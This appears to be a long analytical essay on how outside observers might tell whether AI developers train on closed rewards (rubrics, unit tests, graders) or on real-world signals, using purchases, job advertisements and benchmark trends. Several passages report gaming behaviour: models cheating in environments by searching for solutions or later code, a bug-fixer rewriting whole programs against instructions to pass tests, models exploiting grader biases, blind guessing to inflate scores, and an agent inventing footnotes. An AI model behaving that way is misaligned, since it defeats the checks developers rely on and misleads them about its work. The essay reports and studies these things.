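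Barber and Denain don't name their interviewees, many of whom sell environments and so have a reason to predict growth. But Kourabi and Patel give a similar account. They report that demand is highest for coding and that spending on photography, music and design has also picked up. Work in those fields rarely has a single correct answer, so more spending there probably means more use of rubrics or people's preferences.

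Most of the graders that Barber and Denain describe for office software compare the model's answer with a correct one. In a copy of Excel, for example, the grader checks a pivot table against a reference solution. Coding tasks mostly use unit tests, but one researcher pointed out that some solutions that pass the same tests are better designed than others. A developer that wanted to reward good design would have to add a model grader or a preference model. Its reward mix could therefore change while its spending stayed entirely in coding.

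Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. A model might cheat by searching for the solution online or, in a coding task, by looking at later versions of the code that already contain the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of its own environments, which suggests that this concern is justified. A developer that pays vendors to fix weak graders will spend more per task but may not change its reward sources.

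Developers also need tasks of the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from comparing attempts that all fail. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 per cent pass rate, there is an 85 per cent chance that every attempt in a group of 8 fails, compared with 8 per cent for a group of 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks as their models improve, even if their reward mix stays the same.

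Developers buy some environments for purposes other than training on rewards, such as testing models or collecting successful attempts for another model to imitate. One vendor's employee estimated that customers asked for reinforcement-learning environments 10 to 20 times as often as for tests. But a founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to be more interested in imitation, which is easier to set up. Vendors often can't see how a customer uses their product.

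### What the spending figures count

None of the published figures measures what a frontier developer actually spent on environments in a year. The closest comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

Other figures cover more kinds of data than environments alone. ChinaTalk reports that American companies are selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers, and that environments are a "chunk" of it. Forbes BiH, a Bosnian edition, attributes a similar estimate to industry sources in *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, its account of a Forbes investigation. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that neither report gives a separate figure for environments.

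Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, also had its revenue leaked. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report on the company's finances.

| Amount | Period | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | The year from September 2025 | Environments that Anthropic discussed buying | The Information |
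| About $500 million a year | 2026 | All data bought from American labelling companies by the six largest Chinese developers | Industry sources cited by Forbes |
| $614 million | First half of 2026 | All of Mercor's revenue, 91 per cent of it from AI model developers | A financial document reported by The Information |

Contract sizes provide a rough check on the $1 billion figure for Anthropic. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a contract was often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Twelve contracts of $1 million a quarter would cost $48 million a year, and twelve of $9 million would cost $432 million. To spend $1 billion, Anthropic would need more vendors or larger contracts. The budget might also have included other kinds of data, or Anthropic might have spent less than it discussed.

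Even $1 billion would have been small next to Anthropic's computing costs. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Six months of the environment budget would equal about 6 per cent of that. The comparison is imperfect because the $8.95 billion includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

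A budget of this size would also buy fewer tasks than a large training run can use. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, while the earlier example of a billion episodes needed about 63 million tasks at 16 attempts each. Unless the developer reused the purchased tasks heavily, they would supply less than 2 per cent of the episodes, and the developer would have to make or collect the remaining tasks itself. Interviewees also said that exclusive contracts cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so some of a large budget may go towards secrecy instead of more tasks.

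The Chinese estimate is harder to check. ChinaTalk relays reports that Mercor earned 2 per cent of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, and that AfterQuery, another vendor, earned half of its $100 million in annual revenue there. That would put Mercor's Chinese sales at about $25 million a year or somewhat more, and the two companies' combined Chinese sales at roughly $75 million. The remaining $400 million or more of the estimate would have to come from Surge AI, Turing and other vendors. Surge is large enough to account for much of it, but its Chinese revenue isn't public. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients, so the total may grow.

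Sales to Chinese developers also provide some information about American developers. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. An outsider who obtained a vendor's catalogue could therefore learn what kinds of grader several developers use, though not how often each uses them.

Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who evaluate answers and help train models. Some of this work may go into rubrics or preference data and some into tests. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs environments, so its revenue will now include more from simulated practice. Mercor's customers include Anthropic and Chinese developers, so its sales overlap with the other two figures in the table, and adding the three together would count some purchases twice.

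Investment in vendors is evidence of what investors expect developers to buy. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, which builds simulated workplaces for AI agents, raised $16 million in October 2026 from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Kourabi and Patel point out that investors' money can subsidise the prices developers pay. Developers' purchases can then look smaller than they are.

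### What a change in purchases would show

Rising spending on environments shows that developers want more simulated practice for their models. The graders in these products almost always compute the reward inside the developer's system, so the purchases suggest that episodes using these products have closed rewards. Outsiders can learn very little from the purchases about the developer's other episodes.

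In the earlier illustration, suppose that 95 per cent of developers that train heavily on live use also buy simulated environments, as do 99 per cent of those that don't. Learning that a developer buys them would lower the probability of heavy live use only from 20 per cent to about 19. These figures are invented, but the first should be high because developers can use both kinds of training. Cursor, for example, does most of its training in simulation and has also trained on users' responses.

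Spending would also be slow to show a shift towards training on live users' reactions. A developer with a popular product can collect those reactions without paying a vendor, so its environment budget might not change even if the shift were large. Developers can also keep using environments they have already bought. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser, and that developers reuse such copies for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would be a one-time cost of $6 million and could supply training episodes for years.

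A change in what developers buy would be more informative than a change in how much they spend. If a developer that used to buy coding tasks with unit tests starts buying legal and consulting tasks with rubrics, it is probably moving from automatic verifiers to model graders. That move would change its reward mix, but all of the rewards would still be closed.

Recent environments are so realistic that this distinction is easy to miss. In December 2026 The Atlantic described Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer created by Turing, according to a summary by the radio station WOWO. Its simulated employees have salaries, personal lives and performance reviews, and they gossip and argue by email. Another simulation covers a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility and includes more than 100 invented documents, among them a death certificate. Vendors hire former lawyers,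 bankers and consultants to create scenarios like these.

No court will rule on the model's work in the lawsuit, so its rewards are closed, like the contract lawyer's scores in the earlier example. The rewards for Cirrus Sleep are closed too. Even if the simulation included sales figures that rose when the model made good decisions, a program written by the vendor would still generate them. Whether practice in these environments makes a model better at real work is a separate question.

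If a developer bought access to live systems, that would be stronger evidence of open rewards. Barber and Denain list partnerships between AI developers and software companies, including Anthropic with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. They think the software companies probably help build environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. If a partner let a developer train on copies of its software, the rewards would be closed. If the partner reported what real customers did with the model's work, the developer could compute an open reward, though it might want that information only to measure the product's success.

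Google doesn't need a partner for this, because it owns Docs, Sheets and Maps and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to eventually train its Gemini models on this behaviour, and think internal politics is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Such training would not appear as a purchase.

Physical laboratories are easier to spot because they need buildings, robots and materials. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build an AI scientist, is setting up a large laboratory so that physical experiments can supply its training rewards. Google DeepMind planned to open an automated materials laboratory in 2026. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, more than the $100 assumed in the earlier calculation.

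OpenAI appears to be moving in the opposite direction. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that developers should train frontier models without internet access. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* that the company built a simulated internet for its agents. This makes rewards from live websites less likely, but it doesn't rule out rewards from users, because OpenAI could still record people's responses to ChatGPT and bring them into the closed system later.

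### Sorting job advertisements by reward source

A developer's payments to vendors can fall while its use of closed rewards grows, because it may hire its own staff to do the same work. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to rely less on companies such as Surge and Mercor. Job advertisements can reveal this shift, and outsiders can sort them by the reward the work would help produce.

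| Job | Duties to look for | Reward source it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Environment engineer | Building copies of software, test suites or task generators | Automatic verifiers or model graders (closed) |
| Rubric writer, sometimes called an expert or AI tutor | Writing answer keys or rubrics, or choosing between answers | Automatic verifiers, model graders or preference models (closed) |
| Online-learning researcher | Updating a deployed model from users' responses | User-behaviour signals (open) |
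| Engineer placed with customers | Adapting a model to a client's work and measuring the results | Real-world outcome signals (open), but often no reward at all |
| Laboratory engineer | Running experiments that a model proposes | Real-world outcome signals (open) |

The duties in a job advertisement are a better guide than the title to which row it belongs in. "Reinforcement learning engineer" could fit several rows, so an advertisement that doesn't describe what the model learns from belongs in an "unclear" group. So does one that mentions only "improving models from production feedback", which could refer to stored conversations or a preference model as easily as to online reinforcement learning.

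Two people should sort the same advertisements separately, to see how much the labels depend on personal judgement. Suppose they sort 100 advertisements into closed and open, each labels 70 as closed, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). They therefore agreed on 22 more than expected by chance, about half of the possible 42. With agreement that low, a small change in the counts from one quarter to the next would not be good evidence that hiring had changed.

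Nobody appears to publish regular counts of job advertisements sorted this way, but analysts and reporters have described a few that can be placed in the table. Barber and Denain point to postings by xAI and Anthropic for in-house environment work, which belong in the first row. According to Kourabi and Patel, xAI has advertised for AI tutors since it launched and was hiring more in early 2026. Tutors belong in the second row, though the job title alone doesn't show whether they write rubrics or compare answers.

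OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired "forward deployed engineers", who work directly with customers. Kourabi and Patel presume that Anthropic's engineers help build custom models, as a similar team at OpenAI does. A custom model might be rewarded for a client's real results, but those rewards would not necessarily affect the flagship model that everyone else uses. Job advertisements for these engineers are therefore weak evidence about which rewards the flagship is trained on.

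Mercor's advertisements also fit the second row. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from September 2026, reports that the company offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour, lawyers $60 to $150 and finance experts $60 to $180. The industry average for AI trainers is $31. The experts write medical cases, legal questions and maths problems that are hard enough for a model to get wrong, then correct its answers. Their work could produce answer keys, rubrics or tests, all of which are closed.

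The pay figures support the earlier estimate that experts can't score most episodes one by one. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour, which comes to about 13 million hours a year. At half an hour per episode, that is enough time to score 26 million episodes, less than 3 per cent of the billion in the earlier example, even if every expert did nothing but score episodes for one developer.

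The number of advertisements is a poor measure of the reward mix. A developer might employ 500 rubric writers and 10 researchers who train the model on live use. The rubric writers would make up 98 per cent of these staff, but the researchers' system could still supply half of the episodes because it runs automatically. Changes within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows. A developer's first ten advertisements for online-learning researchers would be more informative than a rise from 500 advertisements for rubric writers to 600.

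Even a clear advertisement for such a researcher has a modest effect on the odds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer trains heavily on live use. Suppose also that half of the developers that do so would post such an advertisement in a given year, and that a tenth of the others would post one for research or future plans. Finding an advertisement would raise the probability of heavy live use to 56 per cent, while finding none would lower it to 12 per cent, partly because a developer can move existing staff to the work without advertising.

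Outsiders can't link much of the hiring to a developer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers that recruit coders, lawyers and journalists to write prompts and grade answers for leading developers. One worker asked the reporters to withhold her real name because her contract had confidentiality clauses. Soon after she started, the number of people on her project tripled, an increase that wouldn't have shown up in a count of the developer's own job advertisements.

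Counts of hires can overstate the number of workers. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, as Longreads reports, so a count of hires would include her seven times. The number of advertisements can also differ from the number of hires, because some advertisements never lead to a hire and a company may leave one online to collect applications or to hire many people. Mercor's chief executive says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. If he is right, many of its advertisements describe work that developers want but haven't yet obtained, though he has a reason to make demand sound strong.

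Job advertisements can be better than technical reports only in their timing. A developer usually hires people before they build a system, and builds the system before training a model with it. If hiring takes three months, building takes six and training takes three, an advertisement gives outsiders a year's notice of a change in the released model. Because of this delay, outsiders can't use this year's advertisements to explain the behaviour of this year's models, and some of the advertised projects will end before they affect any model.

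## Progress on tasks that are hard to check compared with tasks that are easy to check

Purchases and job advertisements show what a developer plans to train on. After training, outsiders can look at which tasks its models have improved at. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so models should improve fastest at work that a program can score easily. If developers found a good source of rewards for other work, progress on it should speed up and the gap should narrow.

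In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei stated as a rule that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution looks like, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, and that its abilities will have a "jagged edge" as a result.

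Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Verifiability* that to practise a task, a model must be able to restart it, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. He thinks models can improve at other tasks only by imitating people or by generalising from what they have practised. Live use doesn't meet his first condition, because a developer can't replay a real customer's request.

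### What makes a task hard to check

A task can be hard to check because testing the answer takes years, or because people disagree about what makes an answer good. Wei's example of the first kind is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. A short story is an example of the second, since readers can judge it in minutes but may never agree. Yang's *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks with subjective standards from tasks that merely take a lot of resources to verify. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham makes a similar distinction between "internal" properties, where human judgement is the final authority, and "external" ones, which depend on facts about the world.

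The goal can also be vague. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay from May 2026, calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether someone achieved it.

| Source of the difficulty | Example | Rewards that could train a model on it |
|---|---|---|
| The result comes late | Whether a diet improves health | Real results after a long wait (open), or records of old cases (closed) |
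| Checking costs a lot | Whether every claim in a long report is true | Experts' or model graders' checks (closed), or laboratory results (open) |
| People disagree about quality | Whether a story is good | Rubrics and preference models (closed), or readers' reactions (open) |
| The goal is vague | Improving a company's website | A rubric that someone writes for the task (closed), or customers' behaviour (open) |

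Every row has a closed option, so progress on a hard-to-check task never proves that a developer used open-world signals. Cunningham regards internal properties as easy to verify, because a language model can predict what people will think of a piece of writing. A developer could therefore improve its model's fiction without any new information from outside. Improvement in choosing treatments or business strategies is stronger evidence of open-world signals, because it depends more on facts that can only be learned from the world.

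Developers can also make a hard-to-check task easy to check. Wei points out that competition maths problems are trivial to check with an answer key, as are some programming problems with good test cases. A rubric also helps with checking legal memos, though less reliably.

### Progress on both sides

Progress has been greatest in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of the hardest level, Tier 4, when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98 per cent.

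Coding scores have risen less evenly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 56 per cent on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of work done by typing commands, compared with 37 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Astra scored 68 per cent and Sol scored 72 per cent.

The best-known test of office work is *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations. In a typical task, a model receives a spreadsheet of purchase orders and must produce another that lists likely data-entry errors. Human experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. GPT-4o scored 13.7 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprinted news report. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when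 OpenAI released the test in autumn 2025, scored 47.6 per cent. In November 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that the best models were scoring more than 85 per cent.

Experts did the grading for the 2025 scores, but it isn't clear who did it for the 85 per cent. OpenAI also offers an experimental automated grader for the 220 tasks it has made public. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same 220 tasks, gives models access to the web and a command line, and rates them from blind comparisons. It reports an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, instead of a win rate against professionals. Its ratings aren't comparable over time. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1890, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 later led with 1866, but that was on version 2.1 of the test, so the lower rating doesn't show that the best model got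 worse.

Scores on whole freelance projects started much lower. The Washington Post (2026) reported in January that AI systems had failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to the copy of the article on The Lowdown Blog (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 1.3 per cent of the projects and its predecessor completed 0.8 per cent.

Experts' opinions of writing are harder to turn into a trend. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data behind an article they had already published and asked it to write its own version. The model then received about forty comments over two rounds, but the result still had so many small errors that the writer would have preferred to start again. The writer gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would write these articles better by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by late 2028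 or early 2029. This is one person's view of one article, and the writer knew which version came from the model.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, measured how well an agent could design a benchmark, an open-ended research task with no answer key. The agent wrote test problems, reviewed other models' attempts and revised the problems over ten rounds. A good benchmark is valid but difficult, so a low score for the models that attempt it is a good result for the agent. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a researcher supplied detailed instructions and source material, Claude scored 66 on a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, but 84 on one about research ideas that had already failed. The unaided result comes from a single run on a topic that the agent chose, so some of the difference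 may come from the topic. Outsiders would also need results from after October 2026 to see whether agents are improving.

### Comparing the rises

Percentages are awkward to compare because a rise from 90 to 99 is a bigger achievement than one from 50 to 59. A common remedy is to convert each score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 2.2 and 99 per cent becomes 4.6. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent therefore adds 0.4, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent adds 2.4.

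| Test | Scores | Rise in log-odds | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 6.7 | Problems solved |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 37% to 56% | 0.8 | Programming tasks completed |
| GDPval | 47.6% to 85% | 1.8 | Comparisons with a professional that the model won or tied |
| Remote Labor Index | 0.8% to 1.3% | 0.5 | Freelance projects completed |

In a little over a year, the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem rose about 800-fold, while the odds of matching or beating a professional on GDPval rose about sixfold. Measured in natural log-odds, Tier 4, the easy-to-check task, gained about 4.9 more than GDPval. This fits Wei's rule and gives no sign of a new reward source for office work.

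The subtraction is much less reliable than it looks. One reason is that Epoch changed the maths problems between the two scores. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems where the original had 50, after an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to pass, the early model would have solved 5 of every 58 sound problems, or 8.6 per cent. The rise would then be 6.1 instead of 6.7, a difference too small to matter much.

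Ceilings have a larger effect. Astra's score of 97.6 per cent means it solved 42 of the 43 problems. If it had solved 41, the rise would have been 6.0, and if it had solved all 43, the rise would have been infinite. Low scores are equally sensitive. The Remote Labor Index result is equivalent on this measure to a rise from 50 to 62 per cent, although on a test of a few hundred projects it would mean only one or two more successes.

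GDPval has a different kind of ceiling, because its expert graders can make mistakes. If they picked the worse document 10 per cent of the time, a model whose work was always better would score only 90 per cent. A score of 85 per cent would mean that the model's work was better in about 94 per cent of comparisons, and its true rise in log-odds would be 2.8, a full point more than the measured rise. If a model grader replaced the experts for the later score, some of the measured rise could also come from the change of grader.

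The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks, because people who build benchmarks leave out what they can't grade. The hard-to-check tasks in the comparison are therefore the easiest of their kind to check. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of GDPval. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with professionals on it by early 2026, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch attributes this gap to the clean, closed-ended tasks that benchmarks need.

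GDPval may no longer count as hard to check. In its tasks, the model receives a file and has to produce a document, and vendors now sell training environments with similar tasks, reference solutions and rubrics. A developer could narrow the gap between hard-to-check and easy-to-check tasks just by writing rubrics for this kind of work.

A change in the pace of progress on one test is more useful than a difference between two tests. GDPval's best-known scores rose by 1.7 in log-odds over the 15 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and by at least 1.8 over roughly the next year. The pace was about the same in both periods, so these scores give little reason to think that developers found a powerful new reward for office work after 2025. A jump to several times that pace, with the same experts grading, would be worth investigating.

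### Other reasons for progress on hard-to-check tasks

Part of the gap in progress between coding and writing may exist because developers spend more on coding. Epoch AI notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay makes programming worth about nine times as much. The gap could narrow once coding improves enough for developers to turn to other work, even if they keep using the same kinds of reward.

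#### Transfer from checkable training

Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's other work. In Epoch's experiment, weak data analysis, poor graphs and a lack of context about the writer's preferences hurt Claude's article more than its prose did. A model that learned data analysis through automatically scored coding tasks could therefore write a better article, even if its developer had never rewarded good writing.

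Such transfer seems to have limits. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of training with automatic verifiers. Models improved broadly in areas that pretraining covers well, such as maths, code and science. They improved meaningfully at working with tables, simulations and logic puzzles when developers trained them directly on those tasks. They also tended to overfit to the few kinds of instruction that programs checked in training, and followed unfamiliar ones less well.

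Training with a verifier can make hard-to-check qualities worse. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a small model to fix bugs, rewarding it for passing unit tests. It learned to pass more tests by rewriting whole programs, even though its instructions told it to correct the code without starting over. A programmer would find such fixes hard to review. A second version, trained to imitate human fixes, made small edits but often failed the tests.

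The researchers then combined the two methods. They trained another model, the discriminator, to tell human fixes from the bug-fixer's, and used the reward

R = C × D

where C is 1 if the fix passes every test and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent while the edits stayed about as small as people's. In an experiment on stories, the same approach raised the model's win rate against human authors from 2 to 22 per cent, according to a model grader that had not taken part in the training. A developer could thus improve qualities that no program can check by collecting good human examples, and the reward would remain closed.

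#### Better pretraining

A model pretrained on more or better text will usually improve at everything, including tasks that its developer never uses in reinforcement learning. It may also gain more from later reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues conclude that the strength and coverage of the base model strongly affect these gains, and Cursor's experiment with three versions of one model, described earlier, suggests the same. Better pretraining can also make rubrics more useful, because more of the model's attempts will be good enough to earn different scores.

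Outsiders can test this explanation only for developers that release the base model alongside the finished one. If base models improve as much as finished models on a hard-to-check task from one generation to the next, pretraining probably accounts for most of the finished models' gain.

#### Inflated scores

Some reported gains come from a difference in the number of attempts, not from any improvement in the model. Tu and colleagues found that researchers often give a newly trained model many tries at each problem and its base model only a few. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in one try has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries. Comparing those two figures would suggest a large improvement even if training hadn't changed the model.

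Another explanation is that models trained with automatic verifiers mostly stop saying "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason left only 63. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy was 17.4 per cent before this training and 17.1 per cent after. If a test counts blanks as wrong, lucky guesses raise the score. For example, a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets half of them right scores 30 per cent. If it also guessed at the other 400 and got a tenth right, it would score 34 per cent, a rise of 0.2 in log-odds without any new knowledge. Guessing doesn't explain all of the gains, because accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 34.6 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

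A model may also have seen test problems during pretraining. Tu and colleagues checked for this by giving models part of a problem and seeing whether they could supply the rest. When they matched attempts, prompts and test versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They still consider verifier training effective for tasks like maths and code.

These problems mostly inflate scores on easy-to-check tasks, so the true gap may be narrower than it looks. Scores on hard-to-check tasks can be unreliable too, because they often rely on model graders. Tu and colleagues report that changes as small as reordering the options can shift a grader's verdicts by as much as some of the gains developers announce.

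#### Rubric rewards

The main alternative to open-world rewards is a better rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the short fiction of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The first attempt used the standard method, a model grader with a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off after a few hundred steps, because the model was learning the grader's biases more than it was learning to write.

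The researchers' own method uses a frozen copy of the original model to grade stories by comparing them in pairs. For each criterion, a story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats, so a story that beats five of seven others gets 0.71. The researchers add a new criterion every 100 steps, give it half the weight, and split the rest equally among the older ones. By the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion, the weight has shifted toward a newer one.

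People preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model 70.5 per cent of the time. In a separate test judged by a model, the win rate was 73.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. The method also raised scores by 14.6 per cent on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health.

The method works because the model can recognise a good story more reliably than it can write one. When the original model wrote several stories and picked the one it judged best, that story beat a single attempt more than half the time, and its advantage grew with the number of stories.

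The training used no human ratings, new data or stronger model. A win rate of 70.5 per cent is a gain of 0.9 in log-odds, about half the rise on GDPval. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one compares a small model with its earlier version and the other compares frontier models with professionals. But the study shows that a developer can improve a model's creative writing considerably using only its own system. Li and colleagues also report improving models' writing with rubrics matched to experts' judgements.

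#### Live feedback

No study covered here isolates the effect of feedback from live users on hard-to-check work. The nearest evidence is Cursor's A/B test of Composer, where user measures improved by around 2 or 3 per cent. A gain that small would be indistinguishable from noise on a test like GDPval. Live feedback could have a larger effect over many updates, but an outsider who sees a large jump on a hard-to-check test should probably suspect rubrics or pretraining first.

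### Whether developers can simulate office work

Lee thinks the gap between hard-to-check and easy-to-check tasks will be slow to close, and draws on robotics to explain why. Figure, a robotics company, trained a simulated robot to walk, and the real robot could then walk without any adjustment. Researchers had less success using simulation to teach a robot to hammer a nail. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand. A small error in simulating the forces involved can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

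Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking because training can closely match real use. A programming language follows the same rules in both, and a proof that satisfies a proof checker will probably satisfy mathematicians. Almost every other white-collar job involves dealing with people, which he considers nearly impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI agents will spread through law and finance in 2027 as widely as they did through software engineering in 2026.

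This is a different obstacle from Wei's. A developer may be able to score a lawyer's letter with a rubric but have no good way to simulate the other side's response.

The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) supports Lee's view of office work. It cites a study in which Norwegian workers spent 12 per cent of their hours in meetings, mostly to plan, solve problems, share information and coordinate projects. Much of the knowledge people share in meetings exists only in their heads. However, the workers spent the other 88 per cent of their hours on other activities, many of which may be easier to simulate.

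The Epoch writer's experience suggests that people aren't the only obstacle. The writer also asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. This task involves no other people, is probably easy to simulate, and is easy to check by looking at the result, but models in early 2026 still did it badly. One agent gave up on copying the text normally and started reading it from screenshots, and another invented the footnotes.

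Developers are trying to simulate people anyway, as the fictional companies described earlier show. According to WOWO, the imaginary pillow manufacturer's employees regularly burn out and rarely take time off, which raises the concern that models could learn unhealthy norms from them. Li and colleagues used simulated people during reinforcement learning to make research agents better at working with humans. As mentioned earlier, Cursor complained that a model trained this way adapts to the simulator's mistakes.

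GDPval can't settle the disagreement, because its scores show that models can learn to produce professional documents, while Lee's claim is about what happens when a client or colleague reacts to those documents. If people are too hard to simulate, outsiders could treat rapid progress in work that depends on people's reactions as strong evidence that a developer was training on real reactions, but the same progress would be very weak evidence if simulated clients are good enough.

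### A result that would separate open-world rewards from rubrics

An outsider needs a task on which experts' opinions can differ from real results, such as writing fundraising letters. The outsider has an old and a new version of a model write letters for the same charity, asks professional fundraisers which they prefer, and has the charity send both sets to randomly chosen people. The numbers below are invented.

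| Experts who prefer the new letters | Recipients who donate, old to new | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% to 5% | Rubrics or a preference model |
| 50% | 5% to 7% | Rewards based on real results |
| 70% | 5% to 7% | Unclear, since better pretraining or a very good rubric could do this |

The second row would be the most informative. A rubric contains what experts already believe about good letters, so training on it should produce letters that experts like. A model that raises more money without impressing them has probably learned something they didn't know. The charity would have to send about 2,200 letters from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent.

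In the running illustration, an outsider starts with a 20 per cent probability that a developer trains heavily on live use. Suppose 90 per cent of such developers would show a large rise on GDPval, as would 80 per cent of the others, because rubrics and pretraining can also produce one. Seeing the rise would increase the probability only to 22 per cent. If 40 per cent of developers that train heavily on live use would show the pattern in the second row, compared with 5 per cent of the others, seeing that pattern would increase the probability from 20 to 67 per cent.

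A developer could produce the same pattern with a closed reward by training a scorer on old records of letters and donations. To rule this out, the outsider could repeat the test after donors' habits had changed, for instance because a once-successful kind of appeal had stopped working. A model trained on current donations would adapt within an update or two, while a frozen scorer would keep rewarding the old appeal.

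## Habits that a reward leaves in a released model

A model's bad habits can be better evidence of how it was rewarded than its improvements at a task, which outsiders usually can't trace to a particular reward. Every reward source has characteristic scoring errors, and training strengthens any behaviour that benefits from them. For example, a model that keeps flattering people may have learned to do so because people rated flattering answers highly.

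*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this idea as a sum for model graders:

score = true quality + bias + noise

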